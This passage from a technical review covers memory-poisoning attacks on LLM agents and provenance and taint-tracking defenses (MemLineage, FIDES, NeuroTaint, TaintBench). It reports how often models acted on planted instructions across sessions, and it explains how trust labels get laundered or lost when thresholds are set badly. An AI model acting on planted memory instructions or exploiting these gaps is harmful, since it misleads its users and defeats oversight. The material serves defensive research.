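Letta's result reversed when the researchers first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations. The planted text then influenced no later tasks in Letta and at most 5.3% in any other system. But a low rate per task adds up over a sequence. In Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, 45.2% of the sequences included at least one later task that turned out as the attacker intended.

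### The same attacks in different agent software

Xu and colleagues repeated the 36 memory attacks with four of the models in another open-source agent program, Hermes. Success rates fell for every model, but none reached zero:

| Model | Nanobot: saved | Nanobot: caused harm | Hermes: saved | Hermes: caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24 | 19 (52.8%) | 12 | 10 (27.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 8 (22.2%) | 7 | 2 (5.6%) |
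| GLM-5 | 9 | 4 (11.1%) | 9 | 3 (8.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 (8.3%) | 1 | 1 (2.8%) |

The two-stage split shows that the improvement had different causes. Qwen3-235B saved half as many instructions in Hermes but still acted on most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved almost as many as before and acted on far fewer. So triggering isn't always a formality once an instruction is in memory, although the Claude figures involve only seven or eight plants. (Three defences that Xu and colleagues tried in Nanobot, all of which worked by showing the model extra text, mainly reduced planting.)

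Hermes's own protections don't explain the drop. Its content scanner matched none of the 89 attack files, and its periodic memory review never removed or replaced an entry. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' own caution, which they think Hermes's larger set of tools brought out. That is plausible, but the comparison changed the whole agent program, so it can't isolate the effect of the tools.

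Results over repeated sessions also differed in Hermes, where Qwen3-235B acted on eight of its 12 planted notes in the first session after planting and on four in the fifth. The notes were still in its memory, but judging from the logs, the agent seems to have found replies and files it had already sent, concluded that the job was done, and stopped.

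## Finding where state survives and recording its origin

Nobody had set up the sent replies and files in Hermes as memory, but they probably changed what Qwen3-235B did. A company that wants to close its provenance gaps therefore has to list every place where text can carry over to a later session, including places not set up as memory. It can then decide what to record about that text.

### Taking the inventory

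Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, suggest finding out who can write to each place where state survives, and whether the software loads it automatically, the agent opens it on request, or only an ordinary program reads it. What the text reaches also matters, because a note can change the agent's decisions if it enters a model's context but has little power if only a format checker reads it. The order of events matters too, because the danger comes from a write that a model reads later.

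Zha and Wang also wrote a program that searches the source code of agent software for routes from stored content to the model's context. In three open-source frameworks it found 31 files or other stores with such a route, and the agent could write to all of them with its normal permissions.

Some routes are easy to overlook. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agent memory, describes how agent software loads rule files such as AGENTS.md in full before the loop starts. A rule file can import other files, so the inventory has to follow the imports. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only once the agent opens something in that subfolder. For skills, the software first loads only the names and descriptions, so a skill's description reaches the model even if the skill is never used. The agent fetches the full text if a skill seems relevant.

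File names can also mislead readers about when an agent loads a file. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, has a file called HEARTBEAT.md for tasks the agent should do when a timer wakes it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw loads this file on every turn. Its long-term memory file loads only in private sessions, not in group chats. In Nanobot, the program Xu and colleagues used for their main tests, the timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default.

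Content can also stay behind by accident. Claude Code can run a team of agents whose members stop when the session ends. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) reports that releases before 2.1.178 left the members' entries on disk, so later runs had to handle entries for agents that no longer existed.

An agent may even read logs. In *InfiAgent* (2026), a framework for long tasks, one workspace folder holds the plans, tool outputs and validation logs. At each step, the software builds the model's context from a snapshot of that folder and the most recent actions, typically ten.

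The table below is an example inventory for an invented purchasing team of five employees with two agents, one for purchasing and one for finance. The team's stores behave like those in common products.

| Where content survives | Who writes it | Who reads it, and when | What happens to information about its origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared project folder | Both agents and all employees | Either agent, on request | A copy may show the copier as the owner. Saving a spreadsheet as a CSV file drops its comments and properties. |
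| Memory file | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent, at the start of every session | The file has only a last-write time, which an edit to any line replaces. |
| Project instructions | Employees, and the agents when asked | Both agents, at the start of every session | The version history shows who added a line but not where they got it. |
| Scheduled-task file | Purchasing agent | Purchasing agent, every 30 minutes, with no user present | The file has none to lose. |
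| Skill folder | Outside developers, through the employee who installs a skill | Both agents: descriptions at the start, full text when needed | Copying the folder by hand loses the download address. |
| Invoice database | Accounting software and both agents | Either agent, by query | A source column survives when someone copies a whole row, but not in an export that omits the column. |
| Document search index | An indexing program | Either agent, at each search | Each passage keeps its document's name until an agent pastes the passage into a report. |
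| Web page cache | The browsing tool | Purchasing agent, until the entry expires | The address and download time disappear with the entry. |
| Run logs | Agent software | Employees, or an agent investigating a failure | The details last until the retention period ends. |
| Message queue between the agents | Purchasing agent | Finance agent, once | The header names the sender, but a file containing only the message text does not. |

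The memory file and the scheduled-task file are the most urgent to fix because the agent automatically reads what it wrote there earlier, and neither file records sources. The database has a source column, but an export can omit it, and an agent may later open the resulting spreadsheet from the project folder.

A company should also test its inventory, since people forget things. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents save users' mistaken claims, runs two isolated sessions and tracks the only files that can carry information from one to the other. A company could adapt this method by comparing its storage before and after a session, then starting a fresh session and logging everything it loads. Any file that the first session created or changed and the second session loaded belongs in the inventory.

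### What the record has to contain

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a general model for provenance with three basic categories, in 2013. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a note. An activity is something that happens over time, such as a session or a tool call. In PROV, an agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the term covers people and companies as well as AI agents.

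PROV links these with a small set of relations. In the vendor case, session 1 *used* the vendor's document and *generated* the note. The note *was derived from* the document, and the document *was attributed to* the vendor. If session 2 records that the payment was derived from the note, anyone can follow the links from the payment back to the vendor.

*Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) applies PROV to a coding agent. In its short example, the agent runs tests, and 75 seconds later the software blocks a shell command because a policy forbids network access. The record links the blocked command to the earlier test run and includes the reason for the block. One query finds other actions that used the same file as a given action, which helps when a file turns out to be bad. The median query took about 13 milliseconds on a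 small record.

In the vendor case, searching only for actions that used the document would miss the payment, because session 2 opened the note but never the document. The search also has to follow the derivation link from the document to the note.

PROV is a vocabulary and does not specify how to protect a record from changes. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, maps its own links to PROV and makes alterations detectable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish how software produces a record from how well the record resists modification. They found little reporting of protection against modification in the 71 works they reviewed.

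A usable record for the clerk's note could look like this. The content hash in the first row is a short code that a program computes from the text, and changing even one character changes the code.

| Field | Entry for the note about the bank account |
|---|---|
| Content hash | The code for the line as the agent saved it |
| Writer | The purchasing agent |
| Sources | The payment section of the vendor's document, with a hash of the version the agent read |
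| Evidence for the sources | The file tool returned the document in this session, and the account number appears in it |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 10:14 |
| Task | The clerk's request to read the document and save whatever would be useful later |
| Trust label | External, because an outsider wrote the source |
| Confirmation | None |

Anyone checking the payment three weeks later can use this record to establish that an outsider supplied the account number and that nobody at the company confirmed it. The record identifies the section containing the limit to one regional office but doesn't repeat the limit itself, so the company also has to keep the document. The hash confirms that the stored document is the version the agent read.

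Each note needs its own record. If one record covers a memory file with a hundred lines, either the whole file is labeled external because of the vendor's line, or the file's general label hides that line's origin. The memory format in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), an agent system that builds its own skills, would make separate records easier. The agent appends each memory as a new block and never edits or deletes old ones, so a record's hash would keep matching its block.

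Content from a search index needs a slightly more detailed record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording the passages returned, their source documents, their similarity scores and the access filter in force. Without a record of the filter, nobody can tell later whether a summary drew on documents that its readers were not allowed to see.

### Inside the file, beside it or out of the agent's reach

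A tag inside the file, such as a line at the top of a note, travels with every copy and email attachment. But anyone who can edit the file can change or delete the tag, and an agent may drop it when rewriting the text. By default, OpenClaw also cuts workspace files off at 20,000 characters, so a tag at the end of a long file may not reach the model.

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes a more reliable way to use tags inside a document. Writers add their requests to an AI agent as annotations in the text. The software records which words each request added, removed or changed, and checks that record against recorded states of the document, so the evidence doesn't rest on the annotation alone.

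A tag can also be stored beside the content, in a companion file or a file system attribute. Editing the text then usually leaves the tag in place, but the tag may describe an older version. The larger problem is that many programs copy the content without the tag.

Since 2004, browsers and email programs on Windows have been able to attach this kind of tag, called the Mark of the Web, to files that come from the internet. The mark is a short text stored in a separate data stream attached to the file, and it often includes the web address. Other programs act on the mark. For example, Microsoft Office opens marked documents in a restricted mode and by default blocks their macros, which are small embedded programs.

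Ordinary file handling can lose the mark. Copying a file to a USB stick usually removes it, because the file systems on most sticks have no separate data streams. Until an update in November 2022, Windows did not pass the mark from a downloaded disk image to the files inside. The archive program 7-Zip added an option to pass the mark to extracted files in 2022 but left it off by default. Even with the option on, 7-Zip lost the mark when one archive contained another. The security company Trend Micro found in September 2024 that attackers were using this flaw against organisations in Ukraine, and 7-Zip's developer fixed it that November.

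In each of these cases, a program made a new file from an old one and did not pass on the mark. An AI agent does the same whenever it takes notes. If the vendor's document had a Mark of the Web, the clerk's agent could read it and save a summary, which would be an ordinary local file without the mark.

The remaining choice is a separate store that the agent can't write to. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps its log in such a store. The application monitors the agent and adds one line for each tool call. Each line includes the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model and a hash of each file the call read or wrote. The agent has no tool for writing to this log, because a record the agent could write would not be good evidence about the agent.

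When someone edits a file in this system, the log doesn't change, so the file's hash no longer matches the logged one and the old record doesn't carry over to the new version. The application labels each file as current, stale or unverified, and it flags any citation that is older than the latest version of the file it cites. It doesn't treat a matching file size and modification time as proof that a file is unchanged.

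The log is a text file in the project folder, so an agent that can run shell commands may be able to change it without a dedicated tool. A company that copies this design should also use the operating system's permissions to block changes. Brueckner and colleagues scored the finished research work, so their evaluation doesn't establish how accurate the log is.

Unlike a tag inside the file, a record in a separate store stays behind if the clerk emails the note to another company. The most practical arrangement is probably to put a short identifier in the note and keep the full record in the protected store. If an agent deletes the identifier, the content hash can still match the note to its record, provided the hash covers only the text and not the identifier.

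### Signatures and append-only logs

Even with protected storage, a system needs a way to detect forged or altered records. Ouyang and Hou (2026) built MemLineage, a memory system that signs every entry. Each approved writer, such as the user or the agent, signs with a private key, and the software checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone without the private key changes a signed entry, the check fails.

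A MemLineage entry contains the note's text, an identifier, the writer, the time and a one-time random value. It also contains a hash of the original source and a hash of everything in the model's context when the agent wrote the note. Each entry has one of four trust labels: trusted, derived from trusted sources, derived from untrusted sources, or external. The entry also lists the earlier entries that the note came from and estimates how much each one influenced it. A signature covers all of these fields, so an attacker can't relabel an external note as trusted.

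MemLineage also adds each entry to an append-only log, because signatures alone would not reveal that someone had deleted an entry. Browsers use the same type of log to monitor website certificates. The log combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash represents the entire log. Any change to an old entry would alter that final hash. To delete a memory, the software adds a notice with the reason and leaves the original log entry in place.

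These protections assume that no attacker controls the computer running the agent or has stolen a key. The final hash sits on that computer, so a company that wants protection from its own administrators would have to store copies of it elsewhere.

Recording and checking the origin of entries adds little delay. In Ouyang and Hou's measurements on a single processor core, the median time was about 214 microseconds to write an entry and 82 microseconds to verify one. Checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took about 718 microseconds. A typical call to a large model takes 0.1 to 1 second, so users would not notice the added time. But these figures exclude any use of a second model to estimate each source's influence, which would add a model call to every write.

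Proofs that an entry is in the log may become slow to produce as the log grows. Producing one took 16 microseconds with 16 entries and 299 microseconds with 256. The time rose 18-fold for a 16-fold increase in entries, which is close to proportional growth. At that rate, a proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. Ouyang and Hou attribute the increase to the logarithm of the log's size, but the logarithm only doubles between 16 and 256 entries. Storing the intermediate hashes can make proofs much faster in logs of this type, so the problem looks fixable.

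### Proof of the writer is not proof of the source

A signature establishes who saved a note and that nobody has changed it since, but not where the writer got the information. Ouyang and Hou tested how much this matters by running three types of attack on an agent's memory in a scripted, deterministic simulation.

In the first attack, the outsider's entry had no signature from an approved writer, so signature checks rejected it. In the second, the outsider's text arrived by a route from which the agent normally saves content, such as a message from another agent. The agent signed the entry, so the signature was valid and the attack succeeded. In the third, the agent read the outsider's text and saved its own summary, again with a valid signature. Signatures and the log therefore stopped only one of the three attacks. MemLineage stopped all three when it also used the list of sources.

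The summary is the hardest of these to deal with because the agent did write it, so the signature is accurate. A signature on the clerk's note would prove that the purchasing agent saved it, but would not show that the account number came from the vendor.

Ouyang and Hou also simulated a case much like the clerk's. In session 1, an agent summarised an outside vendor's document into memory, and in session 2 it retrieved only the summary before trying to send an email. The version that used only signatures treated the summary as trusted and as having no sources, and allowed the email. The software had saved the summary under the user's key, so the record listed the user as its writer. A company should at least give the agent its own key, so that a reader of the record can distinguish what an employee decided from what an agent wrote down for them.

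The simulation tests the checks and doesn't estimate how often real models would send the email. When Ouyang and Hou ran the two-session case with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to send it in 5 of 20 trials, GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10, and GPT-5.2 in none.

### Filling in the sources

The list of sources is therefore the most valuable part of the record, and also the hardest to get right. The simplest way to get it is to ask the model. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) adds required fields to every tool, which the model must fill in with the source of each argument. The source can be the user's request or an earlier tool call. The model must also record whether it copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it. The software removes these fields before it runs the tool.

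The declaration can be wrong if an attacker has manipulated the model that makes it. The model might label an account number as coming from the user's request when the number was in a stranger's email. Agent-Sentry therefore searches for the value in the source the model named and in the text that untrusted tools returned earlier. If it can't match the name of a source to anything, it treats the source as unknown.

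This search works well for account numbers and email addresses, which must be copied exactly to be useful, but poorly for advice or paraphrased claims, which have no exact text to look for. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that such checks reduce but don't remove their reliance on the model's own report.

Agent-Sentry's declarations also cover only a single run. In session 2 of the vendor case, the clerk's agent could truthfully declare that it got the account number from its memory file. The vendor would not appear in the declaration unless the memory file also recorded where the number came from.

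Software can instead observe what the agent reads. K-Dense BYOK does this and labels each link between a step and a file according to the evidence. If a tool names the file it opens, the link is labeled "observed". Shell commands are harder to follow, so the application compares the working folder before and after each one. If another step could have caused the same change, the link is labeled only "inferred". A link based on the model's own report is labeled "declared", and the software never upgrades it. These labels are worth copying because a later check may reasonably accept an observed source for a payment and reject a declared one.

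A log can show that the vendor's document was in the context when the agent wrote a note, but not whether the document influenced the note. If an agent opens twenty files and then writes one sentence, any of the twenty could have influenced it.

An empty list of sources also needs careful handling. MemLineage can automatically treat the entries an agent has just retrieved as possible sources of the next note. In one test, the agent had retrieved nothing and declared no source for a note based on outside text. By default, MemLineage treated the note as trusted, and the attack succeeded. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions that depend on notes with no listed sources. According to Ouyang and Hou's analysis, this would also block one of four legitimate tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction directly. Records should therefore distinguish "the user typed this" from "no source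 known".

Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, avoid missing sources by restricting what each step of a job can read. Every step has a declared list of inputs, and the software gives it nothing else. Each step *v* then gets an identity code:

k(v) = h(specification of v, inputs of v, identity codes of the steps directly before v)

Here h is a hash function. If someone corrects a source, the codes change for every step that depends on it and stay the same for the others, so the software can redo only the affected steps. But someone has to lay out the steps in advance, which is reasonable for a monthly supplier report but much less so for an assistant that gets a different request every hour.

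None of these methods helps with notes that agents wrote before the company began keeping records. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tries to reconstruct the links from ordinary logs. It starts with exact evidence, such as a file name that one tool call returned and a later call used, and treats weaker similarities, such as shared search terms, only as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the draft, which the program accepts only if they are consistent with the order of events and the structure of the record. The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reviewer can ignore those that depend on a model's judgement.

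It isn't yet clear how accurate the reconstructed links are. Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs and describe the first results as promising, but they give no error rates. The method also needs the old logs, which may be gone for an older note about a vendor's bank account. In that case, the record should list the note's sources as "unknown", and somebody has to call the vendor before the agent uses the account.

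## Carrying labels through the language model

Suppose the vendor's document has an external label and the log shows that the agent read it. When the agent writes its note about the bank account, the software has to assign the note a label. This would be easy in an ordinary program, which executes a definite instruction when it copies an account number from a web form into a payment. Monitoring software can copy the label at the same moment, a technique called taint tracking. A language model processes everything in its context window together and produces new text, so nobody can identify the step that carried the vendor's sentence into the agent's note.

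The software can assume that everything in the context window influenced the note, which is safe but eventually spreads the external label to nearly everything. It can instead estimate which sources influenced the note, but a wrong estimate may remove a label the note needs.

### Denning's rule for combining labels

The safe assumption has a long history. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every object in a computer to a security class and specified which classes information may flow into. A result computed from several objects belongs to the least upper bound of their classes, which is the least restrictive class that is still at least as restrictive as each of them. If ℓ(x) is the label of x and ⊔ stands for the least upper bound, the rule is:

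ℓ(result) = ℓ(a₁) ⊔ ℓ(a₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ)

Some classes can be unranked relative to each other. In Denning's example of a database with medical, financial and criminal records, neither medical nor financial data ranks above the other, and a result based on both may flow only to places cleared for both. A set of classes is a lattice if every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

Denning justifies the rule by consistency. If a program may not copy *a* into *c*, it must not store *a* + *b* in *c* either, because the two operations do the same thing when *b* is zero. A paraphrase similarly conveys the same information in new words.

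### FIDES: labels within one run

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that applies this rule to agents. Costa and colleagues describe a cycle with these steps:

1. Each tool labels its results, either as a whole or field by field.
2. FIDES keeps a label for the conversation so far, which is the least upper bound of the labels of all its messages.
3. When the model replies, the reply takes the label of everything the model received, because there is no reliable way to trace influence more precisely.
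4. If the reply requests a tool, FIDES compares the labels of the request and its arguments with the company's policy before running it.
5. The tool's result, and any data the tool writes, take the combined label of the request, the arguments and the stored data the tool read.

Under these rules alone, an agent that opens one outside email can't take sensitive actions for the rest of that run. To avoid this, FIDES limits how much untrusted text enters the model's context window. If a tool result would raise the label of the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

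For example, suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and forward them to a colleague on Slack. The model chooses the action and the recipient without seeing the emails, and the software inserts their text when the call runs. The message body is still untrusted but the recipient is trusted, and a policy can require trust only for the recipient. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this is a form of the Dual LLM pattern, which another system, CaMeL, also uses.

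If the user wants a summary instead, a separate model without tools reads the emails and puts its answer in another variable. FIDES can also restrict that answer to a type, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer limits an attacker's influence to one bit, which a company may decide to accept, whereas free text could carry an entire instruction. One bit can still do harm if the question is whether an account number is correct.

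Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on tool-using agents. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same enforcement with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Both models date from 2024, so newer models may complete more or fewer tasks, but the blocking depends on the labels, not on the model's judgement.

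The protection is much weaker across sessions. Costa and colleagues' formal model attaches labels to stored data, so a memory file could in theory carry a label. But Ouyang and Hou, who built the MemLineage memory system, write that FIDES erases its labels at the end of each execution. In the vendor case, the agent would treat the note as external in session 1, but in session 2 it would open a file with no label.

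Denning described the same failure 50 years ago, with two programs running one after the other. The first program's label could only rise, but it disappeared when the program ended. The second program then produced an exact copy of a secret value, and the copy had the lowest label.

### Label creep

One fix is to save the label with the file. But if labels only ever become more restrictive, the result is label creep, where labels spread until nearly everything has one and ordinary work stops.

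External labels can spread quickly through an agent's memory. Suppose 5% of the entries are external, and the agent reads eight random entries before writing each new one. The chance that at least one of the eight is external is 1 − 0.95⁸, so roughly 34% of the new entries would be labeled external. If the agent then writes each note in the next round from eight of those new entries, the share rises to 1 − 0.66⁸, or about 96%. Real retrieval isn't random, so actual rates will differ, but no step in this process lowers a label.

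Ouyang and Hou tested rules for blocking sensitive actions on 13 scripted tasks, such as bank transfers and emails. In each task, the user wanted a legitimate sensitive action, and the context contained both trusted and untrusted material. When a rule blocked the action if anything external was in the context, the agent completed none of the tasks. A finer rule checked the source of each argument separately and, where possible, replaced an attacker's value with one from a trusted source. With this rule, the agent completed nine tasks, and all 13 of the attacker's values were still blocked.

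Costa and colleagues mention another way to limit label creep. Software identifies which messages influenced an answer, then has the model rewrite the answer with only those messages in its context window. The new answer can take a less restrictive label because the other messages weren't in the window when the model wrote it. This requires another model call, and the software can still choose the wrong messages, but such an error is more likely to make the answer worse than to mislabel it.

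### Laundering

Laundering is the opposite failure, in which a warning label disappears while the content keeps its influence. To define it precisely, let *s* ⇝ *c* mean that source *s* influenced item *c*, so that *c* would have been different in substance if neutral text had replaced *s*. Let ⊑ mean "no more restrictive than". Laundering has occurred when

*s* ⇝ *c*, but not ℓ(*s*) ⊑ ℓ(*c*)

and nobody with the authority to lower the label has done so. The last condition matters because there are good reasons to lower a label. If the clerk phones the vendor and confirms the account number, the company can reasonably mark the number as trusted.

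A short chain in the vendor case could look like this:

1. The vendor's document, labelled external, gives an account number.
2. The agent writes the number into a note, which the software labels as the agent's own trusted work.
3. A month later, an agent compiles a table of payment details from its notes. Every note it uses has a trusted label, so the table gets one too.
4. The finance agent pays an invoice from the table.

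Only the second step broke Denning's rule. At the third step the software applied the rule correctly to a label that was already wrong, so an auditor who checks only the later steps will find no mistake.

### Estimating which sources mattered

To avoid both creep and laundering, software needs attribution, an estimate of how much each input influenced what the model wrote. Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to make this estimate. The simplest gives a weight of 1 to everything the agent had just retrieved or received from a tool, which amounts to Denning's rule. Another uses a second language model to score each source's influence between 0 and 1. The last, which Ouyang and Hou have not yet tested, uses the model's internal attention values, but most commercial models don't expose these.

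A judging model has to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can try to manipulate it into giving a low score. MemLineage passes each source to the judge as quoted data, with an instruction to treat it only as data. It also limits the judge to 20 sources and 2,000 characters from each, which keeps an attacker from overloading the judge with text. But if the bank details are on page six of the vendor's document, they may not reach the judge.

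*LMLineage*, from Lenovo's security lab, gives a better idea of how accurate attribution is in practice. It runs beside the agent and needs no access to the model. For each sentence the agent writes, it finds the best-matching stretch of words in each input document. It then compares meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and credits the closest document. It attributes whatever the match doesn't explain to the model's own knowledge.

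Simple text comparison would not have worked. On 71 hand-labelled sentences, a standard measure of shared spelling averaged about 0.05, well below the cutoff of about 0.51 used in plagiarism screening. The embedding method identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model's own knowledge) for 66% to 79% of sentences, depending on which model wrote them. In longer sessions the researchers assembled from the same cases, accuracy was 55% to 63%.

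The direction of the errors matters more for security than their number. In seven of ten replayed sessions, the program attributed text to the user's question when it should have attributed it to a web page. A security label based on that attribution would treat an outsider's claim as the user's own.

The program's confidence scores would not have revealed these mistakes. They differed from its actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average when it judged which type of source was responsible. All the test sentences were in Chinese, and *LMLineage* leaves security out of its scope, so these results give a rough idea of how hard the problem is but do not measure how well a defence would work.

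### MemLineage's threshold

MemLineage turns attribution weights into labels with a single rule. It numbers its four trust labels from 0 to 3 (trusted, derived from trusted sources, derived from untrusted sources, external), so higher values are worse. An earlier entry that contributed to a new one is its parent. The new entry inherits the worst value among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

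trust(*c*) = max { trust(*p*) : *p* is a parent of *c* and *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ }

Suppose a note has three parents: the clerk's request (trust value 0, weight 0.8), a summary of the company's price list (value 1, weight 0.5) and the vendor's document (value 3, weight 0.4). With τ = 0.30, all three count and the note gets a 3. With τ = 0.45, the vendor's document no longer counts and the note gets a 1. With τ = 0.60, only the clerk's request counts and the note gets a 0, which means it is fully trusted.

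A higher threshold therefore protects less. The threshold, τ, is the amount of evidence the software needs before it passes on a warning, so raising it makes warnings easier to lose.

Ouyang and Hou prove a theorem about chains of notes. If a chain leads from an entry with a trust value of at least 2 to some later entry, and every link in the chain has a weight above τ, the later entry also has a value of at least 2. The proof goes one link at a time:

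- The starting entry has a value of at least 2 by assumption.
- Suppose this is also true of some entry further along the chain. Its link to the next entry exceeds τ, so its value is among those the rule considers for that next entry.
- The rule takes the maximum, which can't be lower than any of the values it considers. The next entry therefore has a value of at least 2 as well, and the argument repeats until the end of the chain.

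Adding trusted parents can't cancel the warning, but the theorem applies only when every link has a weight above τ. Whether the weights are that high depends on the attribution method, and Ouyang and Hou do not prove any minimum accuracy for the weights.

They illustrate the problem with a judge that becomes less confident each time the agent rewrites the material. The weight of link *k* is 0.9 × 0.7^(*k*−1):

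| Link | Weight | Label with τ = 0.10 | Label with τ = 0.30 | Label with τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.630 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.441 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Kept | Lost | Lost |

With τ = 0.30, the label survives four rewrites and disappears at the fifth. MemLineage compares each link's weight with the threshold instead of multiplying the weights together, so a chain in which every link scored 0.9 would keep its label indefinitely. Once the label is gone, a strong later link can't restore it, because the entry that link starts from now counts as trusted.

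A company that tested only one rewrite would conclude that any threshold below 0.9 is safe. For chains of up to five links, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less. That was the highest setting they tried that kept the label throughout, though by the formula anything below 0.216 would also work. Even 0.10 fails at the eighth link, where the weight is 0.074, and at this rate of decline every threshold above zero eventually fails.

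These weights came from a script rather than a real judge. Ouyang and Hou ran chains of one, two, three and five links, so the fourth row is calculated from the formula. The table shows how the rule behaves if confidence falls this way, but it is unclear how fast a real judge's confidence would fall.

### When no source qualifies

If no parent's weight exceeds τ, MemLineage labels the new entry as trusted. Ouyang and Hou argue that the software should not invent an untrusted ancestor without evidence. But this makes the system fail open, which means it allows an action when the protection fails instead of blocking it. An attacker can get a note labeled as trusted just by keeping the attribution method from finding a strong link to its source.

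They tested three ways this can happen. In the first, the missing list of sources described earlier, the attack succeeded. In the second, the list included the external source, but trusted sources accounted for most of the note. With τ = 0.30, MemLineage allowed the sensitive action when the external source's weight was 0.20 and blocked it at 0.50. In the third, the five-link chain, the attack also succeeded.

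A temporary outage of the judge at the wrong moment could also remove the warning from an external note. If the software cannot reach the judge, it gives the link a low weight, which Ouyang and Hou describe as the safe response. But under the default rule, a low weight removes the warning.

Stricter settings closed all three gaps in the scripted tests. Refusing sensitive actions based on notes with no listed source blocked one of four legitimate tasks. Passing on the label whenever the weight is above zero, or lowering τ for repeated summaries, blocked none.

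That last result is only limited reassurance, because none of the four tasks combined an external source with a sensitive action. Two involved only trusted material, and two used an outside document to answer a harmless question. Failures would appear in tasks that combine the two, like the 13 above. If a judge gives every document in the window a small positive score, a threshold of zero has the same effect as the blanket rule, which completed none of those 13.

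Ouyang and Hou also suggest labelling such notes as untrusted by default, or checking the judge against a simpler attribution method. Both would cause more false alarms, and no threshold helps if the software never recorded that the agent had read the document.

### NeuroTaint: labels stored with the memory

Software can record all of a note's possible sources when the agent writes it and decide the note's label later. Cai, Tang and colleagues built NeuroTaint to work this way (*Ghost in the Agent*, 2026). When an agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels of its sources with it. NeuroTaint also writes its whole record of sources and tool calls to disk when a session ends and reloads it when the next one starts.

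Retrieving a labelled note doesn't trigger a warning. NeuroTaint waits for a sensitive action and then looks for traces of each recorded source in the action's arguments, in up to four stages:

1. It looks for a unique code that it added to the source when the agent first read it. Finding the code is near-certain proof of copying, but software can't always add one, for instance to a live web page.
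2. It measures the longest sequence of text that appears in the same order in both, which catches partial copying such as an account number. An overlap of 15% is usually enough.
3. It compares the overall meaning using embeddings, which catches full paraphrases.
4. It splits a long source into short passages and compares each one, since a single relevant paragraph would hardly affect the comparison for a whole page.

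In the vendor case, the payment in session 2 contains the account number from the vendor's document, so the second stage would probably link the payment to that document even though the agent opened only its own note.

Ouyang and Hou point out that NeuroTaint does not sign its stored labels, so an attacker who can write directly to the memory store could replace them.

### Influence that leaves no copied text

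None of the four stages helps if the source changed the agent's action but none of the source's words appear in it. Suppose the vendor's document claims that orders under a certain amount need no second approval. The agent saves this claim and later sends a small payment without asking anyone. The payment contains only an ordinary amount and a familiar account.

Denning called this kind of influence an implicit flow. In Denning's example, a program sets *b* to 0 only if *a* is 0. Anyone who knows that *b* started at some other value can read *b* to learn whether *a* was 0. This works even when *a* is not 0, although the program then never changes *b* and there is no copying for a monitor to observe.

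FIDES does not fully cover implicit flows. An outsider who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the confidential data it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because removing it would essentially mean forbidding any call with publicly visible effects after the agent has read confidential data.

If the four stages find nothing, but the record shows that an external source could have reached the action, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It copies the agent's history, replaces the source in the copy with neutral text such as "No relevant information found", and asks a judging model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports the source as an influence.

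The judge predicts the answer without rerunning the agent, and the confidence score is its own estimate. Testing sources one at a time can also miss influences. If two outside documents make the same false claim about approvals, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the judge may correctly conclude each time that the agent would have acted anyway.

### TaintBench

Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark that labels whether a source influenced an action, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios across 20 open-source agent frameworks. In half, content from a source is meant to reach or influence a sensitive action, while in the rest the source and the action appear without a real connection. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and each detector's verdict was the majority result of five runs.

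Cai and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.928 for NeuroTaint and 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) and recall (the share of real influences the detector finds). NeuroTaint scored 0.921 on precision and 0.935 on recall, compared with 0.505 and 0.540 for FIDES. Some types of scenario show much larger differences than others:

| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint correct | FIDES correct |
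|---|---|---|---|
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Several rounds of paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Source and action unconnected | 140 | 139 | 46 |
| Unconnected, but on the same topic | 14 | 0 | 5 |

The first row is the most relevant to persistent artifacts. A detector whose labels disappear after each run missed 25 of 30 influences that crossed a session or agent boundary, while one that kept its labels missed two.

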